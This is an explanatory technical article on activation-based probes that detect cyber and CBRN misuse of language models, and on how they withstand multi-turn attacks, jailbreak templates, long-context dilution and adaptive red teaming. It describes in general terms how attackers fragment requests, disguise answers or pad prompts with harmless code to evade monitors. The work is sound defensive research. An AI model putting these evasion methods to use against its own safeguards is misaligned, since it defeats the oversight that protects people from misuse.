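# How well activation-based misuse classifiers withstand multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks and adaptive red teaming

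## What an activation-based misuse classifier does and what it must withstand

An activation-based misuse classifier, which researchers call a probe, is a small program that reads the internal states of a large language model while the model processes a text. It flags the text if those states resemble the ones that harmful requests produce. Misuse here means using the model to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon, and does not include harmful behaviour that no user asked for.

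Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get around the refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes separate monitors of inputs and outputs as now standard for the most capable models. Probes are the monitors of this kind that need the least compute.

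The most complete public evidence on how well probes hold up comes from two systems, both guarding models released in 2025. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect cyber misuse of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes read only the user's input, using activations from one layer halfway through the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. Its probe reads the model's answer as it is generated, along with the conversation before it, and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate, more compute-intensive classifier.

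### From activations to a flag

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for the token, called its activation at that layer. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, and each activation has 5,376 numbers, according to the architecture listing in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025). A request of 100 tokens therefore produces 6,200 activations. Each token's activation can also depend on the tokens before it, so the activation of the last token can reflect the whole request. The model computes these activations to produce its next token, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes them as "used, then discarded". A probe reads the activations before they are discarded.

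The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b:

s = w·x + b

To train the classifier, the developer collects texts labelled harmful (y = 1) or benign (y = 0) and runs them through the language model. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, but not the language model itself, so that harmful texts score high and benign ones low. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) maps the score s to a value between 0 and 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy, −[y log σ(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))], a penalty that grows as σ(s) moves away from the label.

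For example, if an activation has three numbers instead of thousands, x = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), and training has produced w = (1.5, 2.0, 0.5) and b = −0.4, then s = 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.4, and σ(s) is about 0.60. The operator chooses a threshold, and the probe flags any text that scores above it. The probe would flag this text with a threshold of 0.5 but let it pass with a threshold of 0.7.

A real text has many tokens and so yields many scores. An aggregation rule combines them into one, most simply by taking their mean. Some probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, but they turn the score into a flag in the same way.

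### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A probe's miss rate, or false-negative rate (FNR), is the share of harmful inputs that it does not flag. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of benign inputs that it does flag. Suppose a probe gives four harmful texts the scores 2.1, 1.4, 0.6 and −0.3, and five benign texts the scores 0.9, 0.2, −0.5, −1.1 and −1.8. If it flags scores above a threshold of 0.5, it misses one harmful text (25%) and flags one benign text (20%). Raising the threshold to 1 removes the false alarm but doubles the miss rate to 50%.

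Error rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The nine texts above make 20 pairs of one harmful and one benign text. The harmful text scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

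AUROC can make a misuse detector look better than it is, because misuse is rare. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, a probe with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1% catches 90 of the harmful requests but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. An operator who blocks every flagged request will want a false-alarm rate far below 1%, and that range is a small part of the area AUROC measures. For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in an earlier Anthropic study of probes, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, instead measured the area over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. This gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. They also considered using the detection rate at one fixed false-alarm rate but found it too noisy.

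### Why developers want probes

The main reason to use an activation-based classifier is cost. A second language model can judge every request, but Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor as capable as the guarded model may double the cost. Smaller monitors cost less, but an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham and colleagues still puts the extra cost of using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 25%. A probe avoids nearly all of this cost because the guarded model has already computed the activations.

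*Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates how much computation a linear probe and a separate classifier each need per token. For a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues assume 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. Each number requires one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377 thousand, operations per token. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B needs about two operations for each of its four billion parameters, or 8 billion per token. The separate classifier therefore needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe.

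This estimate uses different dimensions from those in Ji's listing. With the listed 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per layer, the same formula gives about 667 thousand operations and the factor falls to about 12,000, which doesn't change the practical conclusion. The estimate also omits the part of the separate model's work that grows with text length, so the gap is probably wider on long conversations. Kramár and colleagues likewise put the compute for their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that for a language-model classifier.

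Probes also save time. When a monitor has to check an answer as the model generates it, a probe can score each token while the model processes it, whereas a separate classifier adds a delay of at least one pass through its own layers.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker who can craft text that tricks the model's final output will find it much harder to manipulate the model's internal representations. The earlier study by Cunningham and colleagues raised the opposite worry, that a probe might do worse than a separate classifier against direct attacks because it is part of the model under attack. Both arguments are plausible, and the only way to tell which is right is to test attacks on the probe itself.

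### Reading the request, or the answer too

An input classifier checks only the request. It can stop a harmful request before the model starts to answer, and it covers most of the text the model processes, since input tokens far outnumber output tokens. An output classifier checks only the answer. An exchange classifier checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers, which evaluate the request and the answer together, because attackers had found ways past an older system with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Cunningham and colleagues describe two methods. Some attackers broke a harmful request into innocent-looking fragments, scattered them through a longer text and had the model put them together. Others had the model answer in disguised terms, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier without access to the request.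 It is harder for attackers to find disguises that work against an exchange classifier. A probe on the answer's tokens gets the context of the request without extra computation, because the activation of every answer token already depends on the conversation before it.

The choice also affects how to read the error rates. An input probe judges a request once, before the model has answered it, and the model might well refuse. An exchange probe can flag an answer at any point, and one flag is enough to block the rest, so it has more chances both to catch harm and to raise a false alarm. A miss rate for the Gemini probes and an attack success rate for the Anthropic system therefore measure different things and can't be compared directly.

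### Why cyber misuse is a hard domain

Requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble requests for help defending against one, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming requests, which are far more common. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their domain partly for this reason. A probe that had only learned to recognise the topic of computer security would catch most requests for help with attacks, but it would also flag requests from security defenders.

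A hard negative is a benign input that closely resembles a harmful one. The hard negatives in the Gemini study include questions about how past security incidents happened, requests to review code for weaknesses during development, and queries from students on security training platforms. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled them. Without hard negatives in the test, a low false-alarm rate might show only that the probe can distinguish security topics from unrelated ones.

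The text of a request sometimes doesn't show whether it is misuse. Anthropic's account of the cyber safeguards for its 2026 model Claude Fable 5 sorts requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Penetration testing, in which a security specialist attacks a system to find its weaknesses, counts as high-risk dual use. Whether a test is legitimate or criminal depends on who does it and under what authorisation, and a classifier can rarely establish either from the text alone. Anthropic blocks such requests until it can better restrict access to people it trusts. It also keeps a "safety margin", knowingly blocking some low-risk and benign requests. Error rates in this domain therefore depend in part on each developer's policy about which requests to block, and two developers who label the same request differently will count different errors.

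Anthropic has nonetheless made probes part of its cyber safeguards. *Section 3*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, lists them alongside restricted access.

### Three tests, three kinds of change

A developer fits a probe's weights to a set of training texts. Distribution shift is any difference between those texts and the ones the probe later classifies, and Kramár and colleagues regard it as the key obstacle to using probes in practice. Length is one example. Their short attack prompts have fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long benign prompts in their tests average more than 900,000.

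Some shifts raise or lower all scores by a similar amount, and a new threshold corrects for this. Other shifts change the order of the scores, so that harmful texts score below benign ones and no threshold will help. In a stress test in *Latent Undertow* (2026), even typing errors cut the detection rate of a probe that reads a single token position by 12.0 percentage points at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and resetting the threshold alone did not recover the loss.

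Attackers, unlike users who make typing errors, change their inputs deliberately to defeat a probe. Researchers test for these deliberate changes in three ways.

A multi-turn attack is a conversation that starts out benign or ambiguous and becomes harmful over several turns. A probe trained on single requests is trained on examples where one message carries the whole intent, but here it must detect intent that only becomes clear from several messages together. A fair test also needs conversations that develop in a similar way but never turn harmful, because otherwise a probe could do well by flagging every long discussion of security.

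A static jailbreak presents the same request in a different form. Kramár and colleagues treat each such jailbreak as a function that maps one string to another, for instance by adding a fixed suffix, and apply a list of these functions to harmful requests. The list does not depend on the detector being tested, so the test is easy to repeat and researchers can compare several detectors on identical inputs. However, the test covers only the jailbreaks on the list.

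In adaptive red teaming, attackers try something, learn whether the defence stopped it, and adjust their next attempt. They may well use long conversations and known jailbreak templates. A developer can write a set of multi-turn conversations or static jailbreaks in advance, but the inputs in an adaptive test depend on the detector and will change if the developer alters it. The result also depends on the attackers' skill, how long they keep trying and what feedback they get, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without these details.

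The same prompts can be an adaptive attack on one detector and a fixed test set for another. In the earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on prompts from red-teamers who had worked hard to defeat an older set of classifiers. Those red-teamers did not know about the probes and had no access to them.

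## Splitting the data and scoring the errors

Developers usually divide the available texts into three sets when building a probe. They use the training set to fit the probe's weights, the validation set to choose settings such as the threshold, and the test set to measure error rates. The test set should play no part in the earlier steps. If all three sets are random samples from one pool, the test doesn't measure how the probe performs under distribution shift, so readers can conclude little from a reported error rate unless they know how the developers split the data.

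### Where each kind of data appears in the Gemini study

For their cyber-misuse probes, Kramár and colleagues measure four false-alarm rates on benign prompts and five miss rates on attacks.

| Data | Error measured | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short traffic | false alarms | yes | yes | yes |
| Short hard negatives | false alarms | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | false alarms | yes | no | yes |
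| Ordinary long traffic | false alarms | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | misses | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | misses | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks | misses | no | no | yes |
| Jailbreak templates | misses | no | no | yes |
| Red-team rewrites | misses | no | no | yes |

No prompt appears in more than one split. The splits also contain different kinds of prompts, even within ordinary traffic. The ordinary traffic used for training comes from one Google product, and the validation and test traffic comes from another. The validation prompts are unrelated to programming, while the test prompts are all coding requests. The threshold therefore has to work on a different kind of traffic from the one used to set it.

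Kramár and colleagues used long contexts, jailbreak templates and red-team rewrites only for testing, and made all three sets from short prompts. For the long contexts, they surrounded a short request with code from public repositories until the prompt neared Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They placed an attack before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. For the jailbreak set, they applied known templates to the short attacks in the test set, and for the red-team set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as narratives. These sets are good tests of whether a probe still recognises a request in a new form, but weaker tests of whether it recognises kinds of harmful request that are missing from the short attacks.

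The multi-turn sets differ less from the training data, because the probe also trains on multi-turn conversations, though only 41 of these are attacks. The published breakdown of the 3,175 training texts does not list hard negatives separately, so it does not show how many were included.

Making long prompts out of short ones also risks leakage, where information about the test reaches the probe during development. If a short attack is in the training set and the same attack, surrounded by code, is in the test set, a probe can catch it by memorising the request. Kramár and colleagues compared the requests inside their 2,147 long attacks with the short training data, removed the 1,711 (80%) that matched, and kept 436. Without this check, a low miss rate on long attacks could have come mostly from requests the probe had already seen in training.

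### One score from nine error rates

Kramár and colleagues use a weighted average of the error rates to choose a threshold and rank detectors. False alarms on ordinary traffic get a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. The weight on ordinary traffic is high because misuse is rare, and the weight on hard negatives is low because they consider an occasional false alarm there acceptable.

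The published scores follow from averaging the error rates within each of these three groups first. If T is the average false-alarm rate on the two sets of ordinary traffic, H the average on the two sets of hard negatives and M the average miss rate on the five attack sets, the weighted error is

E = (50T + 2H + 5M) / 57

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kramár and colleagues also test as a prompted classifier (a language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful), gives a worked example. Its false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic are 0.3% and 0.7%, so T = 0.5%. On hard negatives they are 14.09% and 19.67%, so H = 16.88%. Its five miss rates are 8.58%, 6.06%, 13.51%, 8.74% and 20.65%, so M = 11.51%. Then

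E = (50 × 0.5 + 2 × 16.88 + 5 × 11.51) / 57 = 2.04%

which is the published figure. The formula as printed seems to give each of the nine sets its own weight without averaging first, but that would make the error 3.14%.

Averaging before applying the weights splits each weight evenly among the sets it covers. The weight of 50 covers two sets, so each counts for 25. The weight of 2 covers two sets and the weight of 5 covers five, so each of those seven counts for 1. One extra percentage point of false alarms on one set of ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as 25 extra points of misses on one attack set.

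A low weighted error can therefore hide a high miss rate. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments has a weighted error of 2.64%, yet it misses 42% of the red-team rewrites. Those misses add only 0.74 percentage points to the weighted error, so if the probe caught every rewrite and nothing else changed, the error would still be about 1.9%.

Even a ratio of 25 to 1 may be too lenient towards false alarms for some services. In the earlier example of 100 harmful requests in a million, the ratio equates about 10,000 false alarms with 25 missed attacks, so one missed attack counts as much as 400 false alarms. If only 10 of the million requests are harmful, one missed attack counts as much as 4,000 false alarms. The right ratio depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do and on what happens to a flagged user, so an operator who needs a different ratio should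 recompute the score from the separate error rates.

### What happens when the weights change

The weights also determine where the threshold is set. Suppose a developer is choosing between two thresholds, using one validation set of ordinary traffic and one of short attacks. The lower threshold gives 0.5% false alarms and 9% misses, and the higher one gives 0.2% and 17%. With a weight of 50 on false alarms and 5 on misses, the lower threshold scores 1.27% and the higher one 1.73%, so the developer picks the lower one. If the weight on misses drops to 1, the scores are 0.67% and 0.53%, and the developer picks the higher one, which misses almost twice as many attacks.

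Kramár and colleagues first used a weight of 1 for misses. The probe selected with that weight has a false-alarm rate of 0.2% on ordinary short traffic, compared with 0.7% under their later weight. But it misses 39% of multi-turn attacks instead of 26%, and 70% of red-team rewrites instead of 42%. Its weighted error is still lower, at 0.88% instead of 2.64%.

Part of that improvement comes only from changing the error weights. Flash returns a verdict without a threshold, so its decisions are the same under both sets of weights, but its score still falls from 2.04% to 1.32%. For the probe, applying the new weights to the old error rates would give about 1.57%. The rest of the probe's improvement comes from choosing the probe and its threshold by the new score. The probe scores worse than Flash when misses have a weight of 5, but better when they have a weight of 1.

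Kramár and colleagues say they raised the weight once because the miss rates were extremely high. A score that researchers fix before seeing any results is better evidence than one they adjust afterwards. But this adjustment made the probe look worse compared with Flash, and they published both sets of results, so there is little reason to suspect they chose the weights to favor the probe.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

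The Gemini test sets cover changes that the researchers anticipated, such as longer prompts or known jailbreaks. Developers can look for unanticipated changes with leave-one-dataset-out testing. They collect datasets from several sources, train a probe on all but one and test it on the one left out. Repeating this for each dataset shows how well a probe works on data from a source it wasn't trained on.

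The usual alternative is cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer mixes all the datasets, splits the mixture into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test set. Because every dataset then appears in both training and testing, a probe can do well by learning which dataset a prompt came from, for example by associating the layout of office e-mails with the label "benign".

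*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two methods on 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in e-mails or other data that a model processes. The probes were linear and read the activation of a single token at the end of the user's message.

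| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

These figures support Fomin's summary of a gap of 8 to 16 points, although the two printed values for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5. The datasets' official test sets have the same problem, because they come from the same sources as the training data. The Llama probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on them. On one of these datasets, Mosscap, its accuracy was 99.5% when the training data included other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it included none.

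One likely reason for the gap is that 11 of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier that recognizes one of these datasets can infer the label from the source. A separate classifier that read the same activations identified the source dataset 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Fomin doesn't claim that this explains the whole gap, and other results suggest that it doesn't. Average accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and removing the directions in the activations that best identify the source, changed accuracy under leave-one-dataset-out testing by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

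The overall AUROC pools scores from probes that were trained on different collections of data and may use somewhat different scales. Those differences can lower the pooled figure even if each probe ranks its own test set well. They can't fully explain the result here, because the AUROC within single mixed datasets ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, use a cleaner measure on 13 benchmarks. They rank each dataset's malicious prompts against one shared pool of benign prompts and report the results by dataset.

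Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still overstate how well a probe generalises if a similar dataset stays in training. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of direct harmful requests. Fomin found that average accuracy for the pair was 71% when he left out one dataset at a time, but fell to 45% when he left out the whole category. The choice of what to leave out also matters in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of detectors that check whether a model follows rules. A detector scored 0.943 on subject areas it had not seen, against 0.952 when its training included examples from the same area, but its mean AUROC fell to 0.728 when the audit left out a whole data distribution. A developer who leaves out only a topic may therefore see almost no loss and wrongly conclude that the probe generalises.

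*Latent Undertow* used Fomin's method on 29 datasets and found a similar drop in AUROC, from 0.998 to 0.918 for the best type of probe. Accuracy varied far more with which dataset was left out than with the type of probe. Its standard deviation was 25 to 30 percentage points across left-out datasets, compared with about 1 point across the folds of ordinary cross-validation, so a good result on one unfamiliar dataset is weak evidence that a probe will do well on another.

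These gaps can't simply be subtracted from the Gemini results, because Fomin studied mostly prompt attacks on open models with simple probes, while Kramár and colleagues studied cyber misuse with their own data and more complex probes. Given Fomin's finding, though, Kramár and colleagues' miss rate on short attacks may be optimistic for requests written by other people. They say that every test set differs in distribution from the training data, but they don't describe the difference for short attacks, and cybersecurity experts curated the whole collection. Fomin also stresses that leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how well a probe performs on unfamiliar data, not against attackers who adapt to it.

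### Checking a reported error rate

A reviewer can start by checking which sources appear in each split. If every test source also appears in training, even an AUROC above 0.99 is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform on unfamiliar data. Fomin suggests training a classifier to predict the source from the activations as a quick check on whether the datasets are too easy to tell apart. The reviewer should also ask for results by source, since a classifier can fail completely on one source and still have a high average. On one dataset of prompt injections, accuracy under leave-one-dataset-out testing was 98.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0% for Qwen 3.5 2B.

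Removing identical prompts does not prevent all leakage. Kramár and colleagues had to look for training requests inside much longer prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out testing can also leak, because a prompt in the left-out dataset may have a duplicate in another dataset. Fomin's audit found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. All the duplicates were benign, and he expects removing them would, if anything, widen the gap.

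Test data can also influence a probe's design without entering its training set. Kramár and colleagues searched for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. The search used error rates on some long-context data as feedback, so long contexts had already influenced the designs it produced. The researchers retrained the resulting probes on the final training data and cite the designs' strong results on another model and other datasets as evidence that contamination was not significant. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a text-based guard model whose developers were stricter with one test set and didn't query it until the released model was final.

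The reviewer needs to know which data and weights the developer used to set the threshold. The Gemini study is not entirely clear on the data. Its overview of the splits lists ordinary short traffic and short attacks as the only validation data, but its appendix also gives validation counts for long contexts, multi-turn conversations, jailbreaks and red-team rewrites. If any of those helped to set the threshold, the corresponding tests were easier than the overview suggests. The same question applies to the choice of probe, since Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

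Even a threshold set on clean validation data may not suit later traffic. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's Llama probe raised false alarms on 0.4% of prompts in a general instruction dataset but on 17.4% of e-mails from the Enron corpus. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses "calibration transfer" to mean a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-alarm rate on different benign data, and warns that curated prompts can differ substantially from real chatbot traffic.

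In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, thresholds meant to give a 5% false alarm rate gave rates as high as 79% on another dataset. Resetting the thresholds with benign examples from the new dataset met the study's criterion in every configuration tested. An operator can do the same with a sample of real traffic if it contains very few harmful requests, but will have to repeat the process when the traffic changes.

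Finally, the reviewer should check how many prompts each percentage is based on. The Gemini study's main results table gives no error bars, but its percentages imply that the test had 259 multi-turn attacks, 231 long attacks and only 61 multi-turn hard negatives. The selected probe's false-alarm rate of 11.5% on those hard negatives therefore means 7 false alarms in 61 conversations. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of the true rate from a small sample, runs from about 6% to 22%. For the probe's 26% miss rate on multi-turn attacks, the interval is 21% to 32%.

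The test's 17,108 jailbreak prompts are variations on a much smaller number of short attacks, so they carry less information than that many independent requests would. Even several hundred benign prompts are too few to confirm the very low false-alarm rate an operator needs on ordinary traffic. A detector that raised no false alarms on the 812 long benign prompts could still have a true rate of almost 0.5%, or nearly 5,000 false alarms in a million such requests.

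## Turning token scores into one decision

The aggregation rule matters most when texts differ greatly in length, because the same short harmful request can appear in a prompt of a thousand tokens or a million.

The examples below use an invented prompt of 1,000 tokens. Twenty consecutive tokens express a harmful request and score +4 each, and the other 980 score −1 each. The probe flags any text with a combined score above 0.

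### Averages and maxima

Mean pooling averages all the token scores. If sⱼ is the score of token j and the text has n tokens, the combined score is

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

For the example prompt, the mean is (20 × 4 − 980) / 1,000 = −0.9, so the probe misses the request. With these scores, the mean exceeds 0 only if harmful tokens make up more than a fifth of the text. An attacker can therefore evade this rule by adding harmless text.

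Taking the maximum, S = max sⱼ, avoids the dilution, so the example prompt scores +4 however much harmless text surrounds the request. But the result depends on a single token, so a benign text also scores +4 if it contains one stray token with that score.

Two other rules average over a short stretch of text and then keep the highest of these averages. The earlier Anthropic study of probes proposed an exponential moving average (EMA), which updates a running value e at each token:

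eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·eⱼ₋₁, starting from e₀ = 0

The text's score is the largest value of e. With α = 0.5, the setting Kramár and colleagues use, the current token gets half the weight, and the latest three tokens, including the current one, get seven-eighths. A rolling mean instead gives equal weight to a fixed number of recent tokens, here 10.

| Rule | Prompt with 20 harmful tokens | Benign text with one stray +4 |
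|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.9 (missed) | −0.995 (passed) |
| Maximum | +4 (caught) | +4 (false alarm) |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | almost +4 (caught) | +1.5 (false alarm) |
| 10-token rolling mean | +4 (caught) | −0.5 (passed) |

The rolling mean rises above 0 only if at least three tokens in a window of ten score +4. This protects it against isolated errors but makes it miss harmful phrases of one or two tokens.

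Rules that take the maximum token score produce more false alarms on longer texts, because each extra token is another chance for a high score. If each benign token independently had a probability p of scoring above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm on n tokens would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, that is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens but 59% for 900,000, roughly the length of the long benign prompts in the Gemini study. Real token scores are correlated, so the rate probably climbs more slowly than this. Rolling means have the same problem to a lesser degree, because a false alarm then requires several high scores close together.

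### Attention, MultiMax and rolling windows

An attention probe learns during training how much each token should count. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network with two layers of width 100, which gives a shorter vector yⱼ for each token. A learned vector q then sets the token's weight and another, v, sets its score:

aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·yₖ)

S = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·yⱼ)

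The weights aⱼ add up to 1, so S is a weighted mean. Each pair of q and v forms a head, and a probe with several heads adds up their results.

Suppose training has given each harmful token in the example 20 times the weight of a harmless one. The score is then (20 × 20 × 4 − 980) / (20 × 20 + 980) = 0.45, and the probe catches the request that the plain mean missed. But if the same 20 tokens appear in a text of 900,000 tokens, the score falls to −0.998. To catch the request there, the probe would have to give each harmful token over 11,000 times the weight of a harmless one, and training on short texts does not push the weights that high. Attention can therefore withstand more dilution than a plain mean, but only up to a point.

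MultiMax, one of the designs Kramár and colleagues introduce, keeps the heads but replaces each weighted mean with a maximum:

S = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Their Max of Rolling Means attention probe, or rolling attention probe for short, computes an attention-weighted mean within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest one. For a single head, the mean for the window ending at token t is

mₜ = Σ aⱼ (v·yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ

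where both sums run over the 10 tokens up to t, and the text's score is the largest mₜ. Tokens outside a window have no effect on its mean, so a million tokens of harmless code cannot dilute a harmful request. If all the weights are equal, this is the rolling mean in the table above.

An attention probe might seem expensive on long texts, because each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that it needs only two stored numbers per head: the weighted mean A so far and the total weight Z so far. When a new token arrives with weight u = exp(q·y) and score c = v·y, the probe updates them to

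Z′ = Z + u

A′ = A + (u/Z′)(c − A)

and can discard the token's activation. The work therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The rolling attention probe also has to store the values from its current window, which is a small burden at 10 tokens.

### Results on long texts

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes below without any long texts. The last column gives the weighted error over all nine test sets.

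| Probe | False alarms, long benign texts | Misses, long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear, EMA | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
| Attention, switched to MultiMax after training | 44.0% | 0.0% | 21.93% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
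| Rolling attention, switched to MultiMax after training | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.50% |

The results closely match the arithmetic. The linear mean missed 229 of the 231 long attacks but only 14% of the short ones. The attention probe missed 203 of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax to fix attention probes that raise too many false alarms on long texts, but in their own results the attention probe raised no false alarms and instead missed most of the attacks.

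Rules based on single-token maxima, and the fast-reacting EMA, caught nearly every long attack but raised many more false alarms. Adding heads made false alarms more frequent, probably because each head adds another maximum that a stray token can inflate. Going to 20 heads raised the false-alarm rate on long texts from 7.8% to 82.1% for MultiMax, and from 1.9% to 6.5% for the rolling attention probe with MultiMax aggregation. With rolling means as the aggregation rule, the rate barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.0%.

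Some of these false alarms come from the threshold. Scores based on a maximum tend to rise with length for both benign and harmful texts, so a threshold chosen on short texts is too low for long ones. When Kramár and colleagues used their earlier error weights, which favour higher thresholds, the attention probe with MultiMax aggregation flagged 3.8% of long benign texts instead of 44.0%, and missed 2.2% of long attacks instead of 0%. The change of weights may also have led them to pick a different training run, so the threshold might not explain the whole improvement. The 20-head MultiMax probe still flagged 23.4% of long benign texts. An operator with enough long benign traffic could set a separate threshold for long texts, but Kramár and colleagues do not report testing this.

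Results from hallucination detection also suggest dilution. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways of detecting hallucinations, or false statements, from a model's activations. On answers from Mistral-Nemo, max pooling beat mean pooling by 8.1 AUROC points when answers were limited to 256 tokens and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024.

A probe can perform worse when it is trained with one rule and scored with another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took probes fitted to the last token of each text, scored every token with them and kept the maximum. This lowered the AUROC in every case reported. The paper did not test probes fitted to all positions, so the result shows a problem with the mismatch, not with maxima in general. In the Gemini results, switching an ordinary attention probe to MultiMax after training gave 44% false alarms on long texts,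 but the same switch worked well for the rolling attention probe. This may be because rolling attention already trains the probe to give sensible scores to short stretches of text.

Kramár and colleagues selected a probe with a slightly higher weighted error than the switched rolling probe because the selected probe's results varied much less with the random starting point of training. An attention probe trained directly on long texts worked about as well but took far more compute to train.

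The choice of rule matters less when lengths vary less. David and Fomin tested four ways of pooling tokens on chat-style prompts from datasets left out of training. For any one model and layer, the best and worst differed by only 0.5 to 2.8 AUROC points. When Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on public classification tasks, with training and test data from the same distribution, ordinary attention was among the best. On this evidence, a developer whose prompts are all short has little reason to adopt a rolling window.

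### Architecture search and random seeds

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for better designs, starting from a program for an ordinary attention probe. AlphaEvolve produced and tested about 2,500 variations, using the best as examples for later attempts. Each design's score was the largest of several weighted error rates, so good results on most tests could not hide a bad result on one, as they can in the average used in the main comparison.

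Both designs the researchers kept rely on maxima, although the starting program did not. The earlier one is MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The later one records the highest and lowest values across the text and multiplies each token's values by a learned gate, which can strengthen or suppress them. Penalties during training keep its weights small and discourage different parts of the probe from learning the same thing. Its weighted error is 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for ordinary attention. On long texts, it missed 4.8% of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.7% of benign prompts.

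This doesn't show that the search beat human design. When the researchers resampled their training runs, the selected rolling attention probe beat the later AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time, and both beat the linear probes every time. The long-text results are also weaker evidence here because some long texts had guided the search. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether those texts included benign prompts.

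The search had two weaknesses. Because training results vary by chance, it partly selected designs that had scored well by luck, and these improved less on the test data than their search scores suggested. The researchers reduced this effect by training each candidate several times. Late in the run, the programs also began to include obscure comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one instruction had asked for crazy ideas.

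Results vary between training runs, so trying more random seeds (the numbers that fix a probe's starting weights) can lower error. In the Gemini study, choosing the best of 100 seeds by validation error lowered test error by 0.3 percentage points for the median design. Moving from a linear mean to the best architecture lowered it 13 times as much, from 6.4% to 2.5%.

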